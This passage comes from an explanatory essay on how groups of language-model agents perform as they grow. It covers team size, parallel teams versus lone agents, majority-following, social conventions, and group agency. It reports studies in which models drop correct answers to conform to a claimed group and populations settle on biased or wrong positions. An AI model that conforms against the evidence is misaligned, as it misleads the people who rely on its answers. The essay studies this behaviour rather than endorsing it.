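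Their full statistical model explains 37 per cent of the variation in results on held-out configurations. A version with only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36 per cent, so their measurements of coordination add very little. The full model is more useful for ranking arrangements. It picked the best one for 87 per cent of the held-out configurations, compared with 20 per cent for random choice.

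Most teams in the study had three or four agents, and the largest had nine. In the tests of team size, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while decentralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked earlier. The researchers fitted a curve on which the total number of turns grows roughly as $n^{1.7}$, which is faster than the number of agents grows but slower than the number of pairs. The curve predicts about 157 turns for ten agents, compared with 7 for one. However, ten agents is more than any team used to fit the curve had, and the turn counts for different kinds of team lie far from it. With three agents, independent teams took 11 turns and decentralised teams took 26.

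Reading alone can make token use grow with the square of the number of agents. It did in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026), where between one and eight copies of a model discussed a question for three rounds and each copy read everything written so far. Two agents write six replies, and reading all the earlier replies before writing each one adds up to 15 readings. Eight agents write 24 replies, which takes 276 readings.

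To test whether long texts alone were confusing the models, the researchers added meaningless filler so that groups of every size read equally long texts. In abstract algebra, one model still rose from 61 per cent correct with two agents to 73 per cent with four, then fell to 65 per cent with eight. But each percentage comes from 17 questions asked three times, so the difference between four and eight agents is only four answers out of 51. The models date from 2024, and the smallest ones gained nothing from discussion at any group size.

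### When groups branch faster than they merge

Work on much larger groups suggests what the agents' extra activity consists of. In *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, Venkatesh and Cui (2026) recorded 1.5 million interactions in groups of 8 to 512 language-model agents. The agents could divide a task, revise or contradict an earlier claim, or merge several claims into one. The researchers traced each chain of activity back to the claim that started it.

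As groups grew, their longest chains grew much faster than their largest merges. On the fitted curves, the length of the longest chain rises as $N^{0.85}$ and the number of claims in the largest merge as $N^{0.42}$, where $N$ is the number of agents. With 64 times as many agents, a group of 512 should therefore have a longest chain about 34 times as long as that of a group of 8, but a largest merge only about 6 times as large. Venkatesh and Cui call this an integration bottleneck. Any agent can start a new branch by dividing a task or raising an objection, and each branch can lead to more. A merge doesn't start new branches, and the agent making it has to take in several existing ones.

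The reported rate at which chains turned into merges also fell from 0.21 to 0.07. This comparison exaggerates the effect of group size, because the higher figure comes from short chains in small groups and the lower one from the longest chains in groups of 512. The longest chains may merge less in groups of any size. In large groups, the most active tenth of the participating agents also did about a third of the work, because agents were more likely to respond to claims that had already attracted responses.

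Runs with moderate activity succeeded most often, while 68 per cent of the most intense runs failed. Failed runs contained more contradictions and fewer merges than successful ones with similar activity. Hard tasks could explain part of this, since they produce both more argument and more failure. The researchers tested the effect of merging more directly by having their system trigger a merge whenever branching got too far ahead. They report that success improved most where the imbalance had been greatest, which suggests that the lack of merging was at least partly a cause of failure. More merging may therefore be a remedy that does not require a smaller group.

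### Many small teams instead of one large team

A group can avoid merging if it needs only one good result and can recognise it. For example, a program can measure how fast a piece of code runs, so a hundred agents can each write a version and the group can keep the fastest. This method is called best-of-N sampling. The agents never have to reconcile their work, but they also can't learn from each other.

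Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a compromise in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*. They split a hundred agents into ten teams of ten, gave each team a shared forum, and kept the best team's result. The teams had no manager or assigned roles. The 12 tasks included writing fast code for graphics processors (GPUs), formalising mathematical proofs and finding ways to exploit a browser. A program could score each attempt at every task, and agents running Qwen3.8-27B had 12 hours to improve their scores.

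The best of ten teams beat the best of a hundred lone agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, with scores 27 per cent higher on average. The largest gains came on tasks where lone agents rarely succeeded. When formalising a proof of Carleson's theorem, the best team scored 54.8 out of 100 and the best lone agent 19.0. On the four tasks where the researchers also tried a single team of a hundred, ten teams of ten beat it by 8 to 30 per cent.

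Wang and colleagues explain this with a simple formula. If $B$ agents form teams of size $k$, there are $B/k$ teams. Suppose the scores of such teams have mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$, a measure of how widely they spread. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best one is on average about

$$\mu_k+\sigma_k\sqrt{2\ln(B/k)}.$$

Lone agents have a low mean score but the most chances of an unusually good result. A single team of a hundred has only one chance, and since $\ln 1=0$, its expected score is just its mean. Cooperation gives ten teams of ten a higher mean than lone agents, and they still have ten chances.

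The second term grows very slowly, so giving up chances costs little. The square root is accurate only for large numbers of teams, but the exact multipliers are easy to calculate: 2.51 for a hundred attempts and 1.54 for ten. In a task that involved classifying the nodes of a network, lone agents had a mean of 52.1 and a standard deviation of 11.8, and teams of ten had a mean of 79.0 and a standard deviation of 8.5. The formula then predicts

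$$52.1+2.51\times11.8=81.7\qquad\text{and}\qquad79.0+1.54\times8.5=92.1,$$

an advantage of 13 per cent for the teams. The measured advantage was 17 per cent. Across all 12 tasks, the model correctly predicted which method would win on nine. It did poorly where many attempts failed outright or ran into a maximum score, because the scores then don't follow a bell curve. It also treats attempts as independent, whereas copies of one model tend to make correlated errors.

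The teams' higher means show that, at this size, they gained more from cooperating than they lost to coordination. On the network task, a team of ten scored 79.0 on average, while the best of ten agents working alone for the same time scored 69.1. Teams of ten beat the best of ten lone agents on eight of the 12 tasks. Teammates posted what they had tried and how it scored, so others could build on it or avoid it. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes.

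Teams of 100 agents scored lower than teams of 64 on all four tasks. This is one of the few direct observations of a decline in language-model teams of this size, but the evidence is thin because the researchers ran each large team size only one to five times per task. They suggest that copying draws a large team towards one solution too early. Another, simpler reason may be that the forum's index in teams of 64 and 100 listed only the newest posts and those an agent had not yet read. As in the Flag Game, each agent's view of the group did not grow in proportion to the group, so a better index might have prevented some of the decline.

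On three tasks, the researchers replaced the forum with a manager, an agent that assigned work and collected reports, while the workers never heard from each other. The managed teams did worse than both the forum teams and the lone agents, whatever the total number of agents. On one task, locating the source of groundwater pollution, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while the average forum team scored 76.5. Workers had to wait for the manager and could learn of each other's discoveries only through it.

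This result is compatible with the financial tasks, where a coordinator produced the largest gain. A financial question has parts that agents can research separately and combine once at the end, so the coordinator passes on little before then. In the 12-hour tasks, each agent could use the others' discoveries throughout, so a manager who handles every message becomes the shared resource that everyone waits for, as in Gunther's waiting term.

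### Why equal-cost comparisons disagree

Besides best-of-N sampling, another fair comparison for a team is a single agent given more time. Wang and colleagues tried this on the network task, where a single agent averaged 52.0 after 6 hours and only 52.7 after 12. Two agents sharing a forum for 6 hours used the same 12 agent-hours and scored 5.4 points higher. The single agent had largely stopped making progress, so the extra 6 hours were more useful when given to a second agent that could try something different.

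Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026), in *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, found no clear benefit from using a team instead of a single agent. Their team had a planner, an executor that acted and a critic that stepped in when progress stalled, all using the same small model with 7 billion parameters. An automated search improved the instructions for the team and for the single agent, with the same total number of model calls allowed for each. On 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation, the team succeeded 76.9 per cent of the time and the single agent 75.4 per cent, a difference of two tasks. After the search, the team also made 1.8 times as many calls per task.

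The search produced useful instructions only for the executor and left the other two roles' instructions blank. The critic commented 163 times but never changed the executor's decision. The experiment had 134 tasks, so it could have missed a benefit of a few percentage points, but the team scored somewhat lower than the single agent on a second test, on online shopping. The researchers argue that a small model isn't capable enough to play three different roles, and that the extra calls left the team with fewer chances to improve its instructions.

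By contrast, *Evolving Agent Teams* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) found that a team did much better than a single agent with the same number of tokens. The task was to write GPU code for part of the DeepSeek-V3 language model. A single agent using Claude Opus 4.6 wrote code that ran at 0.51 times the speed of code by human experts, and the team's code ran at 0.74 times that speed. Each figure is the better of only two runs.

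Single agents tended to choose an easy design, spend most of their budget tuning it, and never return to the harder design that would have been faster. In the team, a supervisor watched for such dead ends and reassigned agents. At one stage it had one agent work only on a difficult component while another improved the rest of the code, so that failure on the component would not delay the other work. A fixed team of four, using the newer Claude Opus 4.7, reached only 0.55. The comparison is inexact because the models differed, but it suggests that most of the advantage came from reorganising the team rather than from having several agents.

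A third study, *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026), had agents rebuild 200 programs from their documentation and a working copy whose code they could not see. Teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents did better than a single agent but cost three to seven times as much. The study does not show how well a single agent could have done with the same budget.

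| Study | Task | Budget | Model | What counted as the result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dylan and colleagues | Simulated household tasks | Equal calls during the search | One 7B model | A single attempt | No clear difference |
| Kim and colleagues | Six kinds of task | Described as matched | Nine models, up to GPT-5 | One combined answer | From +81% to −70% |
| Wang and colleagues | 12-hour optimisation tasks | Equal agent-hours | Qwen3.8-27B | The best-scoring attempt | Small teams won on 10 of 12 |
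| Cao and colleagues | Fast GPU code | Equal tokens | Claude Opus 4.6 | The fastest correct version | Team won, 0.74 to 0.51 |
| Samway and colleagues | Rebuilding programs | Three to seven times more for teams | GPT-5.6 Sol | One finished program | Teams won |

These studies differ in too many ways to isolate a single cause, but their results are fairly consistent. Having a score that a program can check probably matters most. It lets a team discard its failures, so a bad idea wastes time but does not spoil the result. When agents have to combine their work into one answer or agree on each action, a mistake by one of them can do lasting damage. The advantage of parallel teams may not carry over to the many problems that have no such score.

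The length of the task also matters. On a short task, a single agent still gains from every extra call, so calls used for coordination displace useful work. On a task that takes many hours, the agent may run out of ideas long before it runs out of calls, in which case the calls used for coordination would have achieved little anyway.

A team may gain little if its model is too weak for agents to use information from one another, as happened with the household tasks, or so strong that one agent leaves the others too little to add. When Wang and colleagues repeated their comparison with the stronger DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, teams gained little on tasks that a single agent already did well but still gained clearly on the hard ones.

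How well a team of coding agents performs depends heavily on how it divides the work. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), two models working together did worse than one alone. In the study by Samway and colleagues, a lead agent decided what to delegate. The best choice was to delegate only the planning, so that workers explored how the original program behaved and the lead wrote and tested the new version itself. This worked as well as delegating every stage, at half the cost. Letting agents message each other while they worked did not help, and teams of the weakest model did worse when they could.

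The researchers then gave a strong lead between 2 and 16 cheaper workers. When the workers wrote or tested code, results improved up to four workers and then levelled off. More writers split the program into more files, which the lead had to fit together, and more testers found little new. When the workers explored and planned, results kept improving up to 16 workers. With two workers they were 3.2 per cent better than the single agent's, and with 16 they were 7.1 per cent better. These figures come from a single run, and the advantage of delegating exploration and planning depends on the task. On a smaller test where the agents received the program's structure in advance, delegating the writing worked best, because the agents had much less to find out.

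## Why agreement is not intelligence

A group can reconcile its members' states and still fail, because the members may all agree on something wrong. Army ants sometimes fail this way. They are nearly blind and follow the scent trail of the ants ahead. If some lose contact with the main column, the ants in front may come across the trail of those behind and follow it. They then all walk in a circle, called an ant mill, and may keep going until they die of exhaustion. In 1921 the naturalist William Beebe described a mill 370 metres round, in which each ant took two and a half hours to complete a lap.

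Every ant in the mill follows a rule that normally leads it to food or back to the nest. The rule works as long as some ants in the column respond to where the food or nest is. In a mill, each ant responds only to other ants. Adding ants would not help, because the newcomers would follow the same trail and add their own scent to it.

### When a majority sustains itself

Physicists use a simple model of a magnet to explain how members that copy one another come to agree. Each atom points up or down and tends to point the same way as the rest. This is a mean-field model, meaning that each atom responds to the average of the whole group instead of to particular neighbours. The same mathematics can describe agents that repeatedly choose between two options, A and B. Let $m$ be A's lead, the share of agents choosing A minus the share choosing B. It is 1 if everyone chooses A, 0 if the group is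 evenly split, and −1 if everyone chooses B. An agent that sees a lead of $m$ chooses A with probability

$$P=\tfrac12\left[1+\tanh(Jm)\right].$$

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, and $J$ measures how strongly agents follow the majority. If $J$ is 0, they choose at random. If $J$ is very large, they join even the smallest majority. When all agents choose in this way, the new lead is on average $\tanh(Jm)$, so a lead can sustain itself only if

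$$m=\tanh(Jm).$$

For small leads, $\tanh(Jm)$ is almost equal to $Jm$, so each round of choices multiplies the lead by about $J$. If $J=0.8$, a split of 55 to 45 becomes 54 to 46, then 53 to 47, and the lead shrinks towards $m=0$, the only solution. If $J=1.2$, the same split becomes 56 to 44, then 57 to 43, and the lead grows to about 0.66, when 83 per cent of the agents choose A. If B had started with the small lead, 83 per cent would have ended up choosing B, because the equation has no term for which option is better.

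The threshold is at $J=1$ for a group of any size, but it is sharper in a large group. With $J=0.8$, chance typically gives one option a lead of about 0.2 among 100 agents, a split of 61 to 39 that an observer could mistake for a real preference. Among 10,000 agents the typical lead is 0.02. With $J=1.2$, the majority in a small group can switch sides by chance, but the expected time until this happens grows exponentially with the number of agents, so a large group, like a large crystal, practically never reverses. The strength of influence determines whether a group is above or below the threshold, and adding agents only makes this clearer.

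In other systems, adding agents can itself take a group across the threshold. In a 1995 model of flocking by the physicist Tamás Vicsek and colleagues, agents move across a flat area at constant speed. At each step, an agent takes the average direction of all agents within a fixed distance, plus a random error. Agents in a sparse group drift off course between meetings and have no common direction, while nearly all agents in a dense group move the same way. In a square with sides of 10, where each agent sees to a distance of 1, an agent sees about one other on average if there are 40 agents and about twelve if there are 400. But if the area grows in proportion to the number of agents, the density stays the same and the extra agents do not produce a common direction.

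### How language models follow a majority

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) tested ten language models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, and most of them followed a majority in the way the magnet equation describes. *Science Advances* published the study in 2026 under a slightly longer title. In each run, half the agents started with one meaningless label, such as the letter k, and half with another. A program then picked one agent at a time, showed it every other agent's current label, and asked which label it wanted to support. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, and nobody told them to agree. The labels had to be meaningless because the models strongly preferred "yes" to "no".

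In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus became unanimous in all 20 runs, with each agent choosing about ten times, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. The researchers estimated what they call the majority force, $J$, for each model. The preprint reports that every model followed the same mathematical law except GPT-3.5 Turbo, which to some extent went against small majorities, though De Marzo told ScienceAlert that all the models followed it.

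For most models, the majority force weakened as the group grew, so adding agents eventually made unanimity unlikely. In the preprint, this limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well within its limit at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. The figure for Llama 3 70B is less certain than it looks, because two of the five wordings of the request produced very different behaviour.

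These limits concern complete unanimity, which is much harder to reach than a stable majority. Even when all the others have chosen A, an agent still picks B with a probability of roughly $e^{-2J}$. A group of $N$ agents therefore has about $Ne^{-2J}$ dissenters at any moment, and it will soon be unanimous only if this number is around one or lower, which requires

$$J\gtrsim\tfrac12\ln N.$$

For 1,000 agents, $J$ has to be about 3.5. With $J=2$, about 98 per cent would agree, but unanimity would be so rare that the group would count as too large. The university's press release on AlphaGalileo, *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, describes the limit as the size at which a group starts to split into two factions. Just beyond the limit, the second faction may be only a few agents.

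Poor counting alone does not explain the weaker models' results. When asked for the more frequent letter in a closely balanced list of 501, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80 per cent of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 75 per cent. The correlation between context window length and majority force was 0.49, which could easily be chance with only ten models. Scores on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning predicted majority force better.

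The title's comparison with humans is weak because it relies on Dunbar's number, an estimate that a person can maintain roughly 150 to 300 stable relationships, and no people did the labelling task. In an interview with Dolan (2026), published as *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, De Marzo said that majority-following is "a basic ingredient of coordination, not coordination itself", and that it reveals nothing about whether agents can divide work or reason about others' intentions. Neither label was correct, so the experiment also could not show whether the groups were good at finding the right answer.

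### Conforming to a wrong answer

Some follow-up experiments used questions with a right answer. Dolan describes a preprint by Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia that adapted the psychologist Solomon Asch's conformity tests from the 1950s. Models had to judge, for example, which of two lines was as long as a third. They were always right when they answered alone, but began to give wrong answers when told in the prompt that a group of other participants had given those answers. They conformed more often when the prompt described the others as scientists or judges than as children or chatbots.

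Conformity can also make a group more accurate, depending on where the group starts. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, add a bias $h$ to the magnet equation:

$$P=\tfrac12\left[1+\tanh\big(J(m+h)\big)\right].$$

An agent with a bias towards A behaves as if A's lead were larger than it is. Suppose A is correct, $J=2$ and $h=0.05$. If the group is evenly split, each agent chooses A 55 per cent of the time, and a large group then moves towards A until 98 per cent of its agents are right. Like a majority vote, this turns a slight individual advantage into near certainty. But the tipping point is about 45 per cent of agents starting with A. If only 40 per cent do, the same agents move towards B until 97 per cent of them are wrong.

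A large group cannot stay wrong if its agents are biased strongly enough towards the right answer, A. When the majority force $J$ is 2, the bias is strong enough if agents choose A more than about 74 per cent of the time when the group is evenly split. When $J$ is 3, the threshold rises to 93 per cent. So the strong majority force that lets a model reach unanimity in larger groups also makes it harder for a group to leave a wrong answer.

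De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues measured both quantities for nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, on topics ranging from immigration policy to cats and dogs. They call a group misaligned if it settles on the opposite of what it would choose if its members started evenly split. A group can therefore be misaligned for preferring dogs to cats, so the term does not necessarily mean that the group is wrong or violates human values.

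Groups of 50 agents running Gemma 3 27B chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". From an even start, they always settled on self-identification. When 70 per cent of agents started with biological sex classification, some groups settled on each position, and when 90 per cent did, nearly all groups stayed with biological sex classification. Given "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", groups running the same model always settled on renewable energy, whatever the starting split. The equation implies that groups can get stuck on the disfavoured side in more than 60 per cent of the pairs for Gemma 3 27B, about 60 per cent for a small Gemini model and about 30 per cent for GPT-5 mini. The researchers tested a sample of pairs by starting groups with 95 per cent of agents on that side, and the equation correctly distinguished the pairs on which groups stayed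 there from those on which they recovered.

A group can also keep an opinion after its cause is gone. When the researchers temporarily added enough agents that never changed their opinion, some groups switched sides and did not switch back after those agents had left. The agents had no memory, but each one saw a list of current opinions that still reflected the earlier pressure, so the opinion persisted even though no agent retained a reason for it.

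The agents in these experiments had little opportunity to resist conforming. They saw opinions without arguments, did not see their own previous choice, and had to reply with only an opinion. The models that could reason at length ran with that ability turned off or set to its minimum. Agents that exchange evidence and reason about it at length may well conform less.

### Conventions and collective bias

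Some tasks require only agreement. A country can drive on the left or the right, as long as everybody drives on the same side. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied how language-model agents arrive at such conventions without seeing the whole group. In their naming game, a program repeatedly pairs two of 24 agents at random, and each picks one of ten letters. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they do not. Each agent remembers only its last five encounters, and its prompt does not mention the larger population.

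With each of the four models tested, the whole population came to use a single letter. Three of the models reached this point within about 15 rounds, and populations of up to 200 agents took about as long. The agents could agree despite their limited memory because any letter would do and each agent needed only its recent partners' choices.

Some letters won more often than others, even though the researchers randomised their order in every prompt. To find out why, they reduced the choice to Q and M. Llama 3.1 agents with an empty memory chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By an agent's third encounter, this had risen to 56.3 per cent, and populations then tended to settle on M.

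This bias came from how agents reacted to experience. They almost always repeated a letter after a match and switched after a mismatch. But after two mismatches, an agent that had played M and then Q went back to M 85 per cent of the time, while one that had played Q and then M went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. Each agent already has the uneven reactions that produce the bias, but testing agents with an empty memory cannot reveal it. Flint Ashery and colleagues' description of the bias as one that emerges in the group from unbiased individuals is therefore less exact.

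Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the conventions emerge spontaneously. They showed the game's rules to 14 models, most of which identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best strategy. The agents might therefore be reproducing published research from their training data. Barrie and Törnberg also object that a rule in the simulation code favours the word on which two agents last matched.

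In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli answer that the models believed they were playing against a single partner. If agents had kept the first word that worked, different pairs would have stuck to different words, and the population would never have agreed. The rule in the code treats all words alike, so it cannot explain why some win more often. These arguments defend the claim of collective bias well, but they are less convincing on spontaneity, since a model can use what it learned about coordination in training without knowing how many others are playing.

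A convention can also give way to a small minority. Flint Ashery and colleagues started populations in which every agent used the same letter, then added agents that always used the other one. The share of added agents needed to convert the rest ranged from 2 per cent for Llama 3 70B to 67 per cent for Llama 2 70B, compared with about 25 per cent in an earlier experiment with people. The lowest figure, one agent in a population of 48, is not fully comparable with the others because the Llama 3 agents remembered three encounters instead of five. Overturning the letter that a population tended to favour took a larger minority, and Llama 3.1 populations abandoned their less favoured letter without any such agents. The number of members who support a convention is therefore a poor guide to its stability.

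### Why larger groups become more predictable

Flint et al. used the same game to test the effect of group size. With two words and five remembered encounters, an agent can have only 1,365 different memories, so they could obtain a model's probability of choosing each word for every possible memory. They could then simulate very large populations without running the model again. They tested four models on 11 word pairs that carry social meaning, such as "her" and "his".

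In groups of 24, interaction sometimes strengthened or reversed a preference that individual agents already had, and sometimes created one where they had none. Given the pair "her" and "his", individual agents of all four models had nearly identical tendencies, but Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his". Given another pair, individual Llama agents preferred "straight", but groups of six or more favoured "gay".

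Larger populations settled on the same word more reliably. With GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", the probability of settling on "African" rose with the number of agents:

| Agents | Probability of settling on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

A few lucky early matches can decide the outcome in a small population, but in a large one they cancel out and the agents' average reactions decide it. The population size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. However, large Llama populations failed to agree on two of the word pairs.

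This growing certainty resembles the result of Condorcet's jury theorem, but the theorem assumes that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. In the naming game neither word is right, and a larger population only reproduces its model's bias more consistently. Getting the same answer from repeated simulations is therefore no evidence that the answer is correct. Flint et al. use "misalignment" for any gap between individual and collective preferences, and make no claim about which outcome is desirable.

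Adding agents can make agreement harder or easier, depending on how they interact. Large groups of language models stopped agreeing in the labelling experiment, where every additional agent lengthens the list that each agent reads and the majority force weakens. In the naming game, an agent considers five encounters however large the population is.

### Coherence and accuracy

Coherence and accuracy can occur in any combination. A group is accurate here if its result is correct or achieves what the task requires.

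| | Accurate | Not accurate |
|---|---|---|
| **Coherent** | A swarm of bees moves together to the best nest site its scouts have found. | Army ants in a mill all follow one trail, which leads neither to food nor to the nest. |
| **Not coherent** | People guess the number of coins in a jar and disagree widely, but their average is close. | Four planners announce a workshop for Friday, book the hall for Thursday and order twenty lunches too many. |

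Social influence can make members of a group agree more without making the group more accurate, as happened when students in Zurich saw one another's estimates.

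## When a group has a goal of its own

The argument's fourth premise is that a group can pursue one goal only if its members' states are reconciled. Testing this premise requires a way to tell whether a group has a goal. Agreement among members is a poor sign of one, since army ants in a mill all walk in the same circle without achieving anything the colony needs.

A group goal should pass two tests. It should predict the group's behavior better than the members' separate aims do, and the group should resume pursuing it after a disturbance. Suppose a thousand people are going home from a stadium and the police close a street. Everyone finds another route, so the crowd recovers from the disturbance. But the crowd has no goal of its own, because anyone who knew where each person lived could have predicted what it did.

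Suppose the workshop planner who books halls drops out. If the others cared only about their own parts of the plan, nobody would book a hall. If one of them takes over the booking, that is predictable from the group's goal of holding a workshop on Friday, but not from the members' separate aims. "Separate aims" here means what each member would pursue if the group did not exist, since a member may also adopt the group's aim as its own.

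A group's return to the same state after a disturbance is weak evidence that it has a goal of its own. A marble also rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. Groups of language models settled on renewable energy from any starting split because of each agent's own bias and its tendency to follow the majority.

### How consistent judges form an inconsistent court

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit explain in *Group Agency* (2011) when a group is an agent. On their account, an agent has some representation of how things are, some motivation about how they should be, and the ability to act on both. Their simplest example is a small robot that looks for cylinders lying on their sides and stands them up. A group can meet the same conditions through its members' organised actions, without any mind beyond theirs.

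List and Pettit also argue that one cannot always work out a group's view on a question from its members' views on that question. Their main reason is the discursive dilemma. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. All three accept that the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Was there a valid contract? | Did the defendant break its terms? | Is the defendant liable? |
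|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's answers are consistent, but the majority's three answers contradict the law that all the judges accept. A line-by-line vote on the workshop plan can likewise produce an inconsistent plan, even if every planner submits a consistent one.

Adding judges can make the contradiction more likely. Suppose the defendant did break a valid contract, and each judge has an independent 60 per cent chance of being right about whether the contract was valid and the same chance of being right about whether it was broken. A judge finds the defendant liable only if both answers are yes, which happens 36 per cent of the time. A court of three judges contradicts itself about 12 per cent of the time, and a court of 101 judges about 96 per cent of the time. By Condorcet's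 jury theorem, the majority of a large court is almost certainly right about both the contract and the breach, but almost certainly wrong about liability, because each judge has only a 36 per cent chance of being right about it.

### Ways of escape and their costs

Other voting rules do not remove the problem. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that, for questions connected in this way, no rule can meet all of these demands:

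- It works for any consistent views that the members may hold.
- It gives every member the same influence.
- It decides each question only from the members' answers to that question, and treats all questions alike.
- It always answers every question, and its answers are consistent.

A group therefore has to give up at least one of them.

Majority voting gives consistent answers if an odd number of judges can stand in a row so that, on every question, all those who answer yes are at one end and all those who answer no are at the other. The middle judge is then always in the majority, so the court's answers are that judge's answers, which are consistent. The three judges in the table cannot stand in such a row. Discussion may align members' views in this way, but nobody can guarantee it.

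Letting one judge decide everything also guarantees consistency, but it wastes the others' information. In the example with 101 judges, the court's chance of being right about the contract would fall from 98 to 60 per cent.

A third possibility is to leave some questions open. The court could adopt an answer only if more than two thirds of the judges give it. It could then never adopt the three contradictory answers in the table. If it did, fewer than a third of the judges would disagree with each answer, so at least one judge would have to agree with all three and would be inconsistent. But this court would often decide nothing. With three judges, more than two thirds means all of them. With 101 judges who are right 60 per cent of the time, the court would decide about the contract less than a tenth of the time.

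Finally, the court can vote on the first two questions and deduce the answer to the third. It would then find the defendant liable, and with 101 judges it would be right about 96 per cent of the time. This seems the most attractive option here, but it has drawbacks. Someone has to choose which questions the group votes on. A judge who cares mainly about the verdict can vote dishonestly. Judge 3, for example, could prevent a finding of liability by denying the breach. The court may even reach a verdict that every judge rejects. If liability depended on three conditions and each judge doubted a different one, every condition would pass by two votes to one, and the court would find the defendant liable.

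List and Pettit conclude that a group that wants to act consistently over time must sometimes adopt views that most of its members reject. One method they discuss is to vote on each question as it arises, compare the result with earlier decisions, and reconsider if they clash. They accept that the members' votes and the voting procedure explain everything the court does, but deny that the members' views on liability are enough to predict the court's view on it.

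The fourth premise therefore holds only on a narrow reading. In the court that deduces its verdict, two of the three judges disagree with the decision, yet the court can act on it without contradicting itself. Only the judgements a group acts on have to be consistent, not its members' own views. Somebody still has to remember earlier decisions and check new ones against them.

### Measuring what members carry only together

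A court's procedure is written down, so anyone can see how it reaches its decisions. For groups of agents without a written procedure, *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) offers a statistical measure of whether the group carries information that its parts do not.

In Riedl's experiment, each agent names a whole number, and the group succeeds if the numbers add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They cannot communicate and do not know how many others are playing. Identical agents overcorrect. If the total of ten agents is 30 too high and each lowers its number by 6, the total is now 30 too low. If each then raises its number by 6, the total is 30 too high again. The group does better if some agents change their numbers while others keep theirs.

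The measure relies on synergy, which is information that several sources give together but not separately. If someone tosses two fair coins, neither coin alone reveals whether they match, but the two together do. Redundancy is the opposite case, in which each source gives the same information. For the current guesses $X_i$ and $X_j$ of two agents and some future outcome $T$, the information they provide has four parts:

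$$I(\{X_i,X_j\};T)=U_i+U_j+R+S.$$

$U_i$ and $U_j$ are what only one of the agents reveals, $R$ is what both reveal, and $S$ is the synergy. In one of the tests, $T$ is the two agents' next pair of guesses. Another test looks at the whole group. It takes the group's error $V$, the amount by which the total misses the target, and calculates

$$I(V_t;V_{t+1})-\sum_k I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1}).$$

The formula takes how well the group's current error predicts its next one and subtracts how well each individual guess predicts it alone. Suppose two agents each answer 0 or 1, and their total alternates between odd and even. The current total then predicts whether the next one will be odd or even, but either agent's answer alone may not, in which case the formula gives one bit. The result can be too low. If both agents always give the same perfectly predictive answer, the formula subtracts the same bit twice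 and gives −1, so a negative result does not rule out synergy.

This calculation resembles the first test for a group goal, but it compares the group with its members' current behaviour, not with their aims. A group could score highly while alternating between two errors.

Riedl therefore also measured how well any three agents' guesses predict the group's next error, and compared all the results with shuffled data. Some shuffles mixed up which agent made which guess, and others shifted agents' guesses in time so that they no longer lined up with one another. If the agents were really coordinating, either kind of shuffle should weaken the pattern.

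In preliminary games with 7,150 groups of GPT-4.1 agents, each additional member lowered the odds of success by about 8 per cent. Making the agents' answers more random helped, probably because it stopped them from all reacting alike. In the main experiment, 600 groups of ten agents played with one of three prompts. The plain prompt gave only the rules. The second also gave each agent a persona with a name, an occupation, personality traits and values. The third included the personas and also told agents to consider what the others might do.

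Groups showed some synergy under each of the three prompts, but the evidence from single groups was weak. On the whole-group test, only about 3.5 per cent of groups passed a significance threshold that 5 per cent would pass by chance, so the finding depends on pooling many groups. The pooled evidence was clearest for the plain prompt and weakest for the prompt about thinking of others, so synergy alone is not a sign of better teamwork.

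With the third prompt, the guesses of three agents helped predict the group's next error, which they hardly did at all with the first two. Agents given the third prompt also developed the most distinct and stable habits. The guesses of two agents were usually about as informative as those of three, so the coordination was fairly simple.

But groups with the third prompt did not succeed significantly more often than the others. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with both did better. Riedl interprets this to mean that groups need members who share an aim and contribute different things. The third prompt may have raised success by increasing synergy, but the estimated effect narrowly missed significance. The stronger of the other models tested did succeed more often with personas, while the small Llama 3.1 8B mostly kept overcorrecting. Qwen3, a model that reasons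 at length, sometimes got stuck reasoning about what the other agents would do.

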